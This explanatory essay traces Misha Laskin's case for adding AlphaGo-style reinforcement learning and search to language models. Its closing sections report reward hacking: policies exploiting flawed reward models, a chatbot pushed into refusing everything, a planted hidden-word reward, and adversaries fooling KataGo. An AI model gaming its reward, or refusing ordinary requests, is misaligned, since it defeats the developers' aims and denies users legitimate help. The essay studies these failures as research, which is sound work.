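# Misha Laskin on combining AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning with large language models

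## Who Laskin is and what he found missing in language models

Misha Laskin is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Reflection AI, which he founded in 2024 with Ioannis Antonoglou. The two had worked together at Google DeepMind on Gemini, Google's family of large language models (neural networks that learn to write by predicting text). Antonoglou had earlier been a key engineer of AlphaGo, the program that in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles at the board game Go. Laskin argues that language models gave AI systems breadth, the ability to attempt almost any kind of task, and that AlphaGo shows how to add depth, the ability to finish complex tasks reliably, by combining reinforcement learning (RL) with search. In RL, a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Search means using computation to try several possible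 continuations before choosing one. He says the main obstacle is that, outside games, it is hard to find a score that the system cannot learn to cheat.

Laskin made the case at length in two interviews, Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* (July 2024) and Manifold's *Misha Laskin, Reflection.ai* (March 2025), with the physicist Steve Hsu. The dates matter because language models that reason at length before answering became prominent between the two interviews.

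Laskin was born in Russia and moved to Israel at age one and to rural Washington state at nine, where his parents' copy of Richard Feynman's lectures drew him to physics. He studied physics at Yale and earned a doctorate at the University of Chicago on the fractional quantum Hall effect, then ran a startup that forecast inventory for retailers, a problem he later said he had never felt was his own. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder but proved key to a winning position, and Laskin saw it as a machine finding ideas that people had missed. (He told Manifold that this happened while he was running the startup; Kosner, in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile for Sequoia, puts it earlier.) AlphaGo led him to teach himself deep learning, and he kept asking OpenAI's researchers questions until one of them introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, whose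 Berkeley laboratory he joined as a postdoc. He then joined DeepMind's general agents team in Toronto under Volodymyr Mnih, first author on the paper that began deep RL. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he moved to Gemini, where he led the training of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. In March 2024 he and Antonoglou left to start Reflection.

### Algorithm Distillation, an earlier attempt

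Laskin had already tried to combine RL with the transformer, the neural network design behind language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. At Berkeley he co-wrote *Decision Transformer*, which treated RL as this kind of prediction problem by training a transformer on records of what an agent saw, did and scored to predict the agent's next action. But a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its next action) learned this way does not improve with practice. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the records, which either showed no learning or came in stretches too short to reveal any.

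So they recorded the learning itself. They ran an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch on each of many small tasks and saved the whole history of each run, from the first poor attempts to mastery. They then trained a transformer on long stretches of these histories, each spanning several episodes, or attempts at the task. The training minimises −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where aₜ is the agent's action, hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before and oₜ is what the agent currently sees. Since the actions get better over the course of a history, the transformer can predict them well only by inferring how good the agent is now and what a slightly better one would do. At test time the weights stay frozen, so any improvement comes from the growing record of the transformer's own attempts.

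The method worked on small problems. In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9-by-9 room. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks, and it reached near-optimal scores on mostly new ones. It also learned from less experience than the algorithm it had imitated, although that algorithm ended up slightly better. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to learn in most settings. Near-optimal learning required a context long enough to hold two to four episodes. This was manageable for episodes of 20 or 50 steps, but not, in 2022, for most tasks of practical interest. In the room and maze tests, the new tasks also came from the same family as the training tasks, so there was no obvious way to extend the method to very different work, such as fixing software.

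### How AlphaGo worked

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so a program that tried everything would face about 250¹⁵⁰ sequences. There is also no simple way to tell who is ahead. A chess program can count pieces, but strong Go players judge by gut feeling, as Antonoglou explained in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used one neural network for each difficulty. A policy network proposes plausible moves, so the search doesn't have to consider all 250, and a value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end.

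The team first trained the policy network to imitate human experts. They took 30 million positions from an online Go server and adjusted the network to make the expert's move in each position more probable. On positions it had not seen, the trained network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

The next stage was RL by self-play. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and its only reward was the result of the game, z = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move a played in a position s, the algorithm then shifted the weights in the direction z · ∇ log p(a | s). This is the imitation update multiplied by the outcome, so moves from won games become more probable and moves from lost games less probable. Good moves in lost games also become less probable, but this noise averages out over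 many games. The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The RL network then played against itself to generate training data for the value network. Training the value network on complete human games had gone badly. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, nearly eliminated the problem.

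During a match AlphaGo combined these parts in Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one simulated line at a time. Each move in the tree carries three numbers: a prior probability P from the policy network, a count N of the simulations that have tried it, and Q, the average value of the positions it led to. At each position a simulation follows the move with the largest

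Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The second term is a bonus for promising, little-tried moves. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a move with a prior of 0.4 that has been tried in 99 simulations earns a bonus of 0.004, while an untried move with a prior of 0.1 earns 0.1, so the search picks the untried move unless the other has a clearly higher Q. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position both with the value network and by playing the game out with a small, fast policy. It averages the two evaluations and uses the result to update Q and N for every move along the path. When the simulations end, it plays the most-visited move.

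This program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version beat Lee 4–1. Imitation was still useful alongside RL, because the search worked better with candidate moves from the imitation network than with those from the stronger RL network. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL settles on a single best one.

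### What the successors removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and started from random play. It used a single network to output both move probabilities p and a value v, and it dropped the fast play-outs. The more fundamental change was to put search inside the training loop. In each position of a self-play game, tree search turns the network's first guess p into better probabilities π. Training then moves p towards π and v towards the eventual winner z by minimising (z − v)² − π · log p plus a small penalty on large weights. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

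After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm but used human data, by 89 to 11. Much of the larger network's strength still came from search, which raised its Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

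AlphaZero removed the parts of the method that were specific to Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws, and used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 wins to 40.

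AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out what position follows from a move, and for most real problems nobody can write such rules down. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict the effects of moves instead. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third predicts move probabilities and a value from a hidden state. The hidden state need not resemble the board, as long as the predictions, run five steps ahead, match the rewards and search results that followed. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at the board games and set a record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system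 on 42 of them.

All of these programs needed an outside score, whether the winner of a game or the points on an Atari screen, and none transferred its skill from one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, presents AlphaZero as the first system to be both general and strong. That is true of the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, so each trained player was still limited to one.

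### How developers train a language model

In pre-training, the first stage, a network is trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet, and learns to give a higher probability to each token that comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues a user's text when the user wants an answer. Instruction tuning therefore continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses.

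The last step in the classic pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. RL then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Everything after pre-training is usually called post-training.

In July 2024 Laskin compared this pipeline with AlphaGo's and told Sequoia Capital that the high-level recipe was "actually the same". Pre-training corresponds to AlphaGo's imitation of experts, except that it takes a network "from zero to pretty good on everything" instead of only on Go. Post-training corresponds to self-play RL, which he described as "hardening good behavior". The mathematics supports the comparison in more detail than he gave. Predicting the next token and predicting an expert's next move have the same objective,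 to raise the log-probability of what a human did, and RLHF uses a reward model's score where AlphaGo used the game's outcome, z.

Other parts of the two training pipelines match less closely. Instruction tuning happens during post-training but works by imitation, and by 2025, when he spoke to Manifold, Laskin was counting it as imitation. AlphaGo's tree search has no counterpart in the language model pipeline. And z, the game result, is correct by definition, whereas a reward model is an estimate that RL can learn to exploit, which is one reason the RL phase of 2024 was so much cruder than AlphaGo's.

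One of the Sequoia interviewers asked why pre-training is needed, given that AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Laskin replied that starting from scratch would work everywhere if every task came with a true score, but that Go is a special case because a game ends fairly quickly and has a clear winner. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, relied heavily on imitation, and DeepMind released no "Zero" version of it. RL can only reinforce success that happens at least occasionally, and imitation makes a system good enough to succeed sometimes.

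### Breadth without depth

Laskin's 2024 diagnosis begins with a dead end in his own field, deep reinforcement learning. It had produced superhuman players, but each could do only one thing. He said AlphaGo was probably the deepest agent anyone had built, yet it could not play tic-tac-toe. Training a new agent for every useful task was hopeless, because a single task might take 6 billion steps of experience. ChatGPT came out while he was at the NeurIPS conference in New Orleans. He remembers wondering, during his talk that afternoon, why he was still talking about anything else. The chatbot was weak and could do nothing on its own, but it would answer almost any question. He concluded that he had been making no progress on generality after others had solved it.

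Laskin attributes the breadth of language models to the internet, which he describes as an enormous collection of tasks. A network that learns to predict all of its text picks up some of each task, such as describing historical events from Wikipedia and answering programmers' questions from Stack Overflow. But he argued that the internet has little data on how to think through a long task step by step, so language models came out broad but shallow. This matters most for agents, by which he means AI systems that reason and take as many steps as they need to reach a given goal. In mid-2024, the best coding agents resolved fewer than one in five of the real software issues in the SWE-bench benchmark.

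He blamed this on error accumulation. Laskin gave no figures, but if an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time fails nearly two out of three 20-step tasks. The table also shows that cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% more than doubles the success rate over 20 steps. Laskin thought language models lacked planning. They used computation for learning but not yet, in any scalable way, for search, and AlphaGo was the only proof he knew of that a system's competence could be raised that much.

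The formula assumes that errors are independent and that p is the same at every step of every task, but real agents break both assumptions. Suppose instead that an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and is 90% reliable per step on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 95%, but it finishes about 56% of 20-step tasks because its failures are all in the harder half. Using a single average therefore tends to underestimate how often agents finish long tasks.

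The formula also treats every error as final. If an agent notices and fixes four in five of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises from 95% to 99%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%, even though its first attempts are no better. By March 2025 Laskin could point to a model that did something like this, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which would interrupt its own reasoning with a "wait" and go back. He guessed that its developers had partly planted this habit in the training data. Backtracking helps only when the model notices a mistake and can still undo it, and an email it has already sent is harder to undo than a line of algebra.

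## Learning, search and the scaling of reinforcement learning

Laskin bases his case for adding search to language models on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the RL pioneer Richard Sutton. As Laskin summarised it for Sequoia Capital in 2024, systems that rely on their designers' rules of thumb eventually lose to systems that can use more and more computation. The two ways to use computation are learning and search. Laskin called AlphaGo's combination of the two the most profound idea in AI. Language models at the time used only learning at scale.

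Laskin therefore expected that prompts specifying where an agent should go and what it should do next would disappear. Most agents in 2024 were ordinary language models that developers steered with a series of prompts. He said users would always need a prompt to state the goal.

At least one later project took this approach. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a model of the same name, describes starting RL by prompting the model to reason before answering. The team then retrained the model on its own answers with those prompts removed. For software tasks, the team gave the model a command line, a file editor and a simple loop that runs each command and returns the result, and left the planning to the model.

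### How RL works on a language model

One of the most detailed public accounts of this kind of training is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental model called R1-Zero, the company took a pre-trained model and applied RL directly, with no instruction tuning. For each question in maths, coding or logic, the model produced 16 rollouts, which are complete attempts, each with its own reasoning. A program then compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns these rewards into an "advantage" for each rollout, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

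Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Suppose one of 8 rollouts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training makes the tokens in the successful rollout more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to these advantages and with limits on how much one update can change the model. Rarer successes have larger advantages, so training reinforces them more strongly. If four of the eight rollouts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same values that AlphaGo's self-play training used for a win and a loss.

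If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This sparse-reward problem explains why Laskin valued prompted agents even though he expected the prompts to disappear. He told Sequoia Capital that an agent which already succeeds about 13% of the time, as some coding agents then did, is the best place to start RL. If an agent had a 13% chance of success on every task, 67% of its groups of eight rollouts would include at least one success, compared with 8% if the chance were 1%.

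Developers often skip questions that are too hard. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out questions that no rollout solves. Microsoft AI trained only on problems that the model solved in 10% to 80% of 128 attempts. Skipping hard questions saves computation, but it limits RL to problems the model can already solve some of the time, which raises the question of whether the model learns anything new.

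### Search without a tree

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, without any tree search. The model learned to write longer reasoning, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the right format. This partly replaces search, because the model explores more than one path before it answers.

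Reasoning in a chain of thought is still quite different from AlphaGo's tree search, in which fixed code decides which line to explore next and keeps count of the results, while the networks supply estimates. In a chain of thought, the language model does all of this itself, in text, one path after another. The training signal is also much less detailed. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a better target in every position, whereas R1-Zero received one score for an answer that could run to thousands of tokens, with no information about which tokens had helped.

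DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's approach too, and it failed. The team had the model mark separate steps in its reasoning, ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps guided by a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found, intending to repeat the cycle. DeepSeek gives two reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than a Go position, and when the team limited how far the search could expand each node, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. A value model that can judge a half-finished argument is also hard to train, and without a good one the cycle doesn't keep improving the model. These were early experiments, and DeepSeek did not rule out tree search. It found that search could still improve answers at the time of use if a good value model already existed.

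Laskin was right that the language models of mid-2024 lacked a scalable way to use computation while answering, but the first big improvement came from learned reasoning rather than a tree search like AlphaGo's. OpenAI released o1, the first of these reasoning models, two months after his Sequoia interview. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Sampling more answers from a model without this training doesn't have the same effect. GPT-4o's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when it took a majority vote over 64 separate answers, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. R1 can go back and correct a mistake as it reasons, whereas separate answers cannot build on one another. Voting also raised R1's score, to 86.7%.

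In March 2025 Laskin told Manifold that R1 was still a fairly weak form of RL. He called it "single step", because the model thinks for a long time and then gives one answer. He expected later systems to think, act, see the result and think again, with training that assigns credit across the steps. Microsoft AI's 2026 training also has multiple steps. Its model makes a long series of tool calls in a code repository, and tests then grade the result. But the training gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless edit in a successful attempt gets as much reward as the edit that fixed the bug. AlphaGo's self-play training had the same problem. The finished model still solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, so even this crude credit assignment can produce a capable coding agent.

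### Whether the gains continue

Laskin told Manifold that RL curves tend to be log-linear, which means each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the score. If the rewards are reliable and the model tries reasonable strategies, he said, it "basically never stops learning". He gave the example of AlphaGo, which "never stopped improving". Hsu objected that R1's curve on AIME problems seemed to flatten, so more RL might not help much without a better base model. Laskin conceded that RL algorithms do stop learning in practice, but said there were usually ways to overcome this.

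Part of the difference comes from the measurement scales. Go programs are rated in Elo, which has no maximum, but a test score cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten eventually. The important question is whether it flattens well below 100%, and why.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI processor). In most of them they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

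(R − R₀) / (A − R₀) = 1 / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R is the score after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, which is close to a value the team found for its own method, the model has made 80% of its total gain when C is twice M, 94% at four times M and 98% at eight times M. The middle of this curve looks like Laskin's straight line, and the end looks like Hsu's plateau.

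The team's method had a ceiling of about 61%, the highest of those it compared. The curves were also predictable, and in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely forecast the second. The ceiling supports Hsu, because extending a run that is near it gains almost nothing. But the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and Khatri and colleagues could raise the ceiling by changing the set-up. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method. Letting the model write about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. A larger model outperformed the small one with a sixth of the RL computation. R1-Zero's performance also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

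Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains over thousands of RL steps, but the team changed the run along the way. It raised the maximum output length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, switched to newer base models and restarted after collapses. To carry progress over each time, it trained the new starting model on about a million pieces of reasoning from earlier in the run. It also had more than 5 million problems, nearly a hundred times as many as Khatri and colleagues had. The result therefore supports what Laskin said when Hsu pressed him, that RL runs do stall but engineers can usually get them going again.

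AlphaGo also benefited from self-play, in which the opponent improves along with the player, so each side keeps winning about half its games and always has something to learn from. A fixed set of problems, by contrast, gets used up, because once a model solves a problem in every rollout, all the advantages are zero, just as they are when it always fails.

Even so, a rising Elo rating doesn't guarantee reliability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman program that uses AlphaZero's approach. It won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well, and human experts could learn to win the same way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences, including repeated training against such opponents,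 but newly trained attackers beat all three. Laskin's model of a deep agent can therefore be superhuman in ordinary play and still fail badly in situations that its training rarely covered.

### Whether RL teaches a model anything new

Hsu suggested to Laskin that RL only makes the underlying model behave more usefully, without making it stronger. Laskin agreed about breadth, but argued that on the kinds of task RL trains, the model eventually goes beyond what it knew before. It happens upon a strategy that works, and RL trains it to use that strategy consistently.

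Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. If RL had taught the models new abilities, they should have stayed ahead of their base models however many attempts both got.

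Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. With 128 attempts at each, it is almost certain to solve the first and has about a 92% chance of solving the second. If RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

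Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest grade-school maths problems it solved. Programming problems, where guessing almost never passes the tests, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve. But it needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot explain how the strongest models improve.

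The RL runs in this study were fairly short, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a project by Liu and colleagues from the same year, suggests that longer training can. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

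Pass@k is also a flawed way to decide what counts as new. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would contain a correct solution after enough attempts, so the number of attempts has to be realistic. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If RL on easier problems raised the success rate for each step to 90%, the model would find it about one time in three. None of the steps would be new, but the model could now solve a problem that had been out of reach in practice. This is close to what Laskin means by depth.

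By mid-2026, researchers had not settled whether RL teaches a model to produce new solutions or only makes it favour ones it could already produce. After reviewing more than 150 studies and system reports in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still considered the second explanation possible. They also warned that a higher score can reflect an increase in what the model can do, a more efficient model or just a change in measurement.

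### Move 37 and Laskin's forecasts

Laskin's test for new knowledge was whether a language model could produce an equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37, and in March 2025 he said on Manifold that nothing close had happened yet. He had asked a reasoning model to reproduce his doctoral thesis's derivation of a series of quantities that describe a fractional quantum Hall state. No matter how he phrased the question, the model found the first two quantities, which are in textbooks, but not the third, which he had discovered. He suggested looking again in two years and thought that physics and mathematics might change faster than other fields.

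A discovery of that kind would test Laskin's forecast better than it would test his explanation. It would show that a language model can produce new knowledge, but not how much RL, the base model and the computation spent on the problem each contributed.

In July 2024 Laskin made a much broader forecast, telling Sequoia Capital that something resembling "digital AGI", a universal agent with both breadth and depth, was about three years away, or mid-2027. He set no threshold for it, and people use such terms loosely, so it will be hard to say whether he was right. By March 2025 his prediction was narrower. He expected a language model to be superintelligent in some areas of knowledge work within a couple of years. Success in a few fields could satisfy that prediction, whereas the 2024 forecast requires breadth as well as depth. The description of his July 2025 interview on No Priors' *Asimov*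 (2025) says that superintelligence has already arrived, "at least in an academic sense", but these are the podcast's words, not his.

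## The need for a reward that cannot be gamed

Laskin calls the lack of a ground-truth reward, a score that is correct by definition, like the result of a Go game, the fundamental problem for agents. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that with such a reward "you're kind of guaranteed success", and gave AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota as examples. "Guaranteed" is too strong, given how much AlphaStar relied on imitation. But the reward in these games always identified a win correctly, so none of the teams had to worry that more training would improve the score while making the play worse.

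Most useful work has no ground-truth reward. Software comes close, because a computer can run a program's tests automatically. Researchers call a score from an automatic check a verifiable reward. But tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and Laskin noted that code can pass its unit tests (small tests of individual parts) and still be wrong. A summary of an article has no tests to run. To use RL on such tasks, developers usually train a reward model.

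### How a policy exploits a reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request x. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Training adjusts the model to minimise −log P for the choices people made. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, P is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. The model learns which answers people prefer within the pairs it has seen, and it extrapolates to everything else.

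RL then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that were rare or missing in the comparisons. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. Laskin gave Sequoia Capital the example of developers who want a chatbot to decline certain sensitive requests, so they add examples in which a refusal is the right response. If they include no examples in which the right response to a sensitive question is to answer it, the reward model may learn that refusing is always good. RL can then eventually turn the policy into a chatbot that never answers anything. Laskin suspected that milder versions of this explained why users sometimes found chatbots refusing more often than before.

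The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made much the same argument in August 2024. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it predicts whether an answer looks good to people rather than whether it solves the problem. He said developers cannot run RLHF for long before the policy learns to game the reward model.

This is also why Laskin thought that better search would not have helped the RLHF of 2024. Search picks the continuation with the highest score, so if the scores are wrong, it tends to pick the continuations that the reward model overrates most. AlphaGo's value network also produced only estimates, but it was trained on the true results of millions of games. A reward model gets no such correction unless people keep labelling the policy's new answers.

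### Measuring the damage

Laskin recommended *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) as underrated and said it described the fundamental problem of post-training. The paper measures how true quality changes as a policy is pushed harder towards answers that a reward model scores highly. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and its scores counted as true quality. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

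They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

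Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization later lowers it. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with data up to n = 60,000.

As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, so that the true reward is d(1 − 0.25d).

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
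|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would not know when to stop. Best-of-n is also the simplest kind of search, so this curve directly measures Laskin's point about chess.

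Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall in the true score on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Laskin's chatbot that refuses everything is the same kind of failure. Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to make the true score fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, the true score would keep rising, because about half of any gain in the proxy's score would be real.

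Laskin correctly told Sequoia Capital that the effect appeared at all scales and with all the algorithms in the paper. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But he left out how much the size of the reward model mattered. Larger reward models had smaller values of β and reached higher true scores. In the example above, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak from 1.0 to 1.25 and moves it from about 150 answers to about 1,400.

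The paper also gives little support to Laskin's idea that a policy exploits the reward model once the policy gets smart enough. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and had about the same gap between its proxy and gold scores. The team tested only these two sizes, though, and warned that much more capable models might manipulate their rewards deliberately, in which case the formulas could stop holding.

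More comparisons also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted the results almost as well, and doubling would then take only a million. The experiments only selected among answers a model had already written, so the result still needs testing with full RL training and with human judges.

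### Tasks, environments and checks

Laskin's recipe for agents needs a supply of tasks, an environment to attempt them in (such as a code repository with a terminal) and a way to check the results at scale. He told Sequoia Capital that products could usually supply the tasks and that checking the results was perhaps the biggest challenge. In March 2025 he told Manifold that reasoning models worked because mathematics and textbook programming have large, varied collections of questions with known answers. Nobody had a comparable collection of web-browsing tasks. He added that DeepSeek's paper on R1 was open about everything except data collection, which it barely covered.

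Even in mathematics, the check can fail. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of problems, one with mostly numerical answers and the other with answers such as equations and matrices, which have many equivalent forms. They compared three ways of checking whether an answer matched the known solution. The untrained model averaged 13.3 across their tests.

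| Check used in training | Average after training on simpler answers | Average after training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small language model built for checking | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large general language model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

When answers were complex, training with the small checker left the model worse than before, even though the checker had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of difficult cases. About one in six of the answers it accepted in that set was wrong, compared with about one in 35 of those the large model accepted. Accepting wrong answers is probably more harmful than rejecting correct ones, because RL reinforces whatever gets accepted.

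RL can find a flaw in the reward even if the model's outputs rarely exploit it at first. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for RL, asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday". The share of stories containing the word rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 training steps.

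The company also set writing tasks with explicit rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The word reached half of the answers after 77 steps when the model could gradually get better at following the rules. This took only 47 steps when the one rule that counted was trivially easy, and 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never did. The difference arises because in group-relative RL, if every attempt gets the same score on the real task, only the hidden word separates them, so it determines what the model learns. Tasks of the wrong difficulty therefore waste computation and make reward hacking more likely. However, the company planted this flaw, and flaws in real rewards may be harder to find by chance.

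Another difficulty Laskin raises is that RL "couples" an agent to the tools it trains with. He told Manifold that such an agent would achieve much more depth in its own environment but might not carry its skill over to other tools. He guessed that OpenAI had built Deep Research this way, by giving a reasoning model further RL training with a web browser. This coupling complicates his larger thesis that RL adds depth to the breadth language models already have. If gaining depth reduces breadth, each new kind of work may need its own environment and reliable check.

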